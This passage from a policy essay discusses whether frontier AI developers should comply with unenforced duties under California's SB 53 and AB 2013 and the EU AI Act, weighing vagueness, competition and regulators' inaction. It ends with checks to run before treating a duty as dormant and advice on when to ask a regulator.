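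However, this argument does not give a purely selfish company a reason to comply, because the company's own losses would be the smallest share of the damage in the worst cases. The argument should persuade developers that care about harm to others, and it gives regulators a reason to check other developers early. It also applies only to duties that reduce severe risks. Testing a model for dangerous abilities and securing it against theft clearly qualify, but publishing a summary of training data does not. SB 53 falls in between because it sets no minimum level of safety.

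### Reasons to discount the duties

Vague wording is the best of the usual reasons for doing less to meet an unenforced duty. Developers cannot comply with every possible interpretation, and if a law's standard is "sufficiently detailed," they have to decide how much detail is enough.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google treated the law as binding, but interpreted it in a way that required little of them. All three published something when it took effect in January 2026, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). Google covered all its generative AI services in one brief statement, and OpenAI offered high-level descriptions, such as saying that it also used synthetic data. The paper concludes that none of the disclosures was specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data or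 copyright.

Smaller developers also interpret the rules for themselves. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than 4 million project descriptions, 1 million discussions and 73 million records of changes on Hugging Face, and found only about 1,500 that mentioned the EU's AI Act. Developers who mentioned it mostly stated who was responsible for complying, sometimes naming the people who used their model, and rarely explained how they complied. Some said the Act did not apply because their model was not general-purpose. The search missed developers who complied without mentioning the Act, and many of the projects probably fall outside its main duties, so the count does not measure how many developers broke the law.

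Vagueness can justify interpreting a duty narrowly but not ignoring it. A company interpreting a duty in good faith writes down its reasoning before it needs an excuse, applies the same interpretation when the result is inconvenient, does whatever the duty clearly requires, and is willing to show its reasoning to people who may disagree. OpenAI met the last condition in its dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by publishing its interpretation alongside the model, which let critics challenge it, though the interpretation may still have been wrong. A company that concludes that a duty probably applies but that nobody will check is treating the duty as absent, and its directors are close to the conduct that Strine condemned.

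A developer that follows unenforced safety rules may lose customers to a rival that ignores them, and if that rival then leads the field, the world may be no safer. This is a serious argument against a precaution that delays a release by months, but a much weaker one against reporting an incident or publishing a framework, which are far less burdensome. The developer also may not know what its rivals are doing, because they file many of their safety reports confidentially.

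A rival's breach is not a legal defence. Massey's directors pointed out that the company's rate of violations was close to the industry average. Strine compared this to a child telling its parents that all the other kids are getting caught shoplifting. OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out has the same weakness. A rival's breach does, however, give a compliant developer good reason to ask regulators to pursue that rival.

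Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that companies could satisfy SB 53's reporting requirements with data that doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the risks. The evidence does not rule this out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of developers' safety frameworks uncertain, partly because there are no standardised outside audits. It also cites a study that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

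The usual answer is that documents help outsiders hold a company to its word. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that published frameworks give regulators a written record to use if a developer's safety claims prove false. California's lawsuit similarly compares OpenAI's public assurances with its conduct. Outsiders can also assess the frameworks before anything goes wrong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that detailed public assessments show each developer which criteria it failed to meet and help regulators find gaps in the rules.

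This answers only part of the objection, because documenting a weak plan well does not make a model safer. The objection is therefore a good argument for improving SB 53 or doing more than it requires, but not for skipping the reports. If the reports are just paperwork, a developer saves little by not filing them and gives a prosecutor an easy case.

**Rules that officials have abandoned.** Zachary Price's general principle is that officials cannot cancel a law by inviting people to break it. It also applies if a developer argues that officials have given up on a rule and that reviving it would be unfair. In a 2017 post on the legal blog Take Care, Price describes non-enforcement policies as "playing chicken with the next administration". In a later essay on the subject, he quotes a 2014 Supreme Court decision under which an agency short of resources may change its own conduct but "cannot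 change the law".

The argument succeeds if the legislature has repealed or postponed the duty. It may also succeed if an official with the authority to interpret the law has reasonably said that the conduct is lawful. Neither condition applies to SB 53's main duties or to the EU's duties for models released since August 2025. The AI Office and California's attorney general have both taken steps towards enforcing these duties.

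### Checks before calling a duty dormant

Many companies are badly placed to make this judgment. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which drew on interviews with people in the industry, found that it was often unclear who was responsible for AI compliance and that many companies dealt with risks only after problems arose. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 people, most of whom described organisations that were in the early stages of preparing for the AI Act and relied on manual checklists. Neither paper studied frontier developers, which have more lawyers, but a large company can also fail to make anyone responsible for a duty.

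So a developer should first give a named person the job of deciding, with access to both the lawyers and the engineers. That person should then check the following:

1. **Whether the duty applies now.** National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) advises companies to begin by analysing whether the law covers them. They should look up the date on which the duty starts separately from the date on which penalties start, as the EU's gap year showed.
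2. **Who else could act.** The list should include later officials, other states, customers, victims and shareholders, and the general laws they could use.
3. **Why the regulator is quiet.** A regulator that is hiring investigators or sending questions is probably preparing to enforce. If it depends on complaints, the developer should ask whether anyone outside the company could notice the breach.
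4. **How long the exposure lasts.** This means finding the limitation period and checking whether liability grows each day or with each new model.
5. **What could go wrong.** If the breach could contribute to harm that the company could not pay for, the lack of enforcement should carry no weight in the decision.
6. **Whether the reasoning would survive disclosure.** The company should write it down as if the board, the regulator and a judge will read it.

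A duty is dormant only if the legislature has ended or postponed it, a court has held that it no longer applies, or an authorised official has reasonably interpreted it as not covering the conduct. Otherwise, the duty is unenforced, and the developer should comply with it. The third, fourth and fifth checks can still help a company with limited staff decide which gaps to fix first.

### When to ask the regulator

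It makes sense for a company to ask what a duty requires when the duty is ambiguous, the possible interpretations would lead to different conduct, and the stricter one would be expensive. If the stricter interpretation costs little, the company can follow it without asking. But if a wrong guess could allow severe harm, the company should ask even when the stricter interpretation costs little.

The AI Act suits this approach better than most laws. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes how regulators, companies and auditors together work out what the Act's abstract requirements mean, partly through sandboxes, which are supervised programs for testing AI systems. California's attorney general can say how his office interprets SB 53, but a court could disagree.

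A company should ask the regulator what the law means, for example whether a particular test satisfies the duty, because it could get an interpretation that it can reasonably rely on. If it asks whether the regulator will enforce the duty, it can get at best a promise that, on Price's account, a later official may generally ignore.

Companies have some good reasons to hesitate before asking a regulator whether a duty applies. An inquiry can expose trade secrets, though lawyers can reduce that risk by describing the facts without naming their client. A small regulator may also take months to reply. A worse reason is fear of the answer, because if the regulator says the duty applies, the directors can no longer easily claim they did not know. A company that avoids asking for that reason probably already suspects what the law requires.
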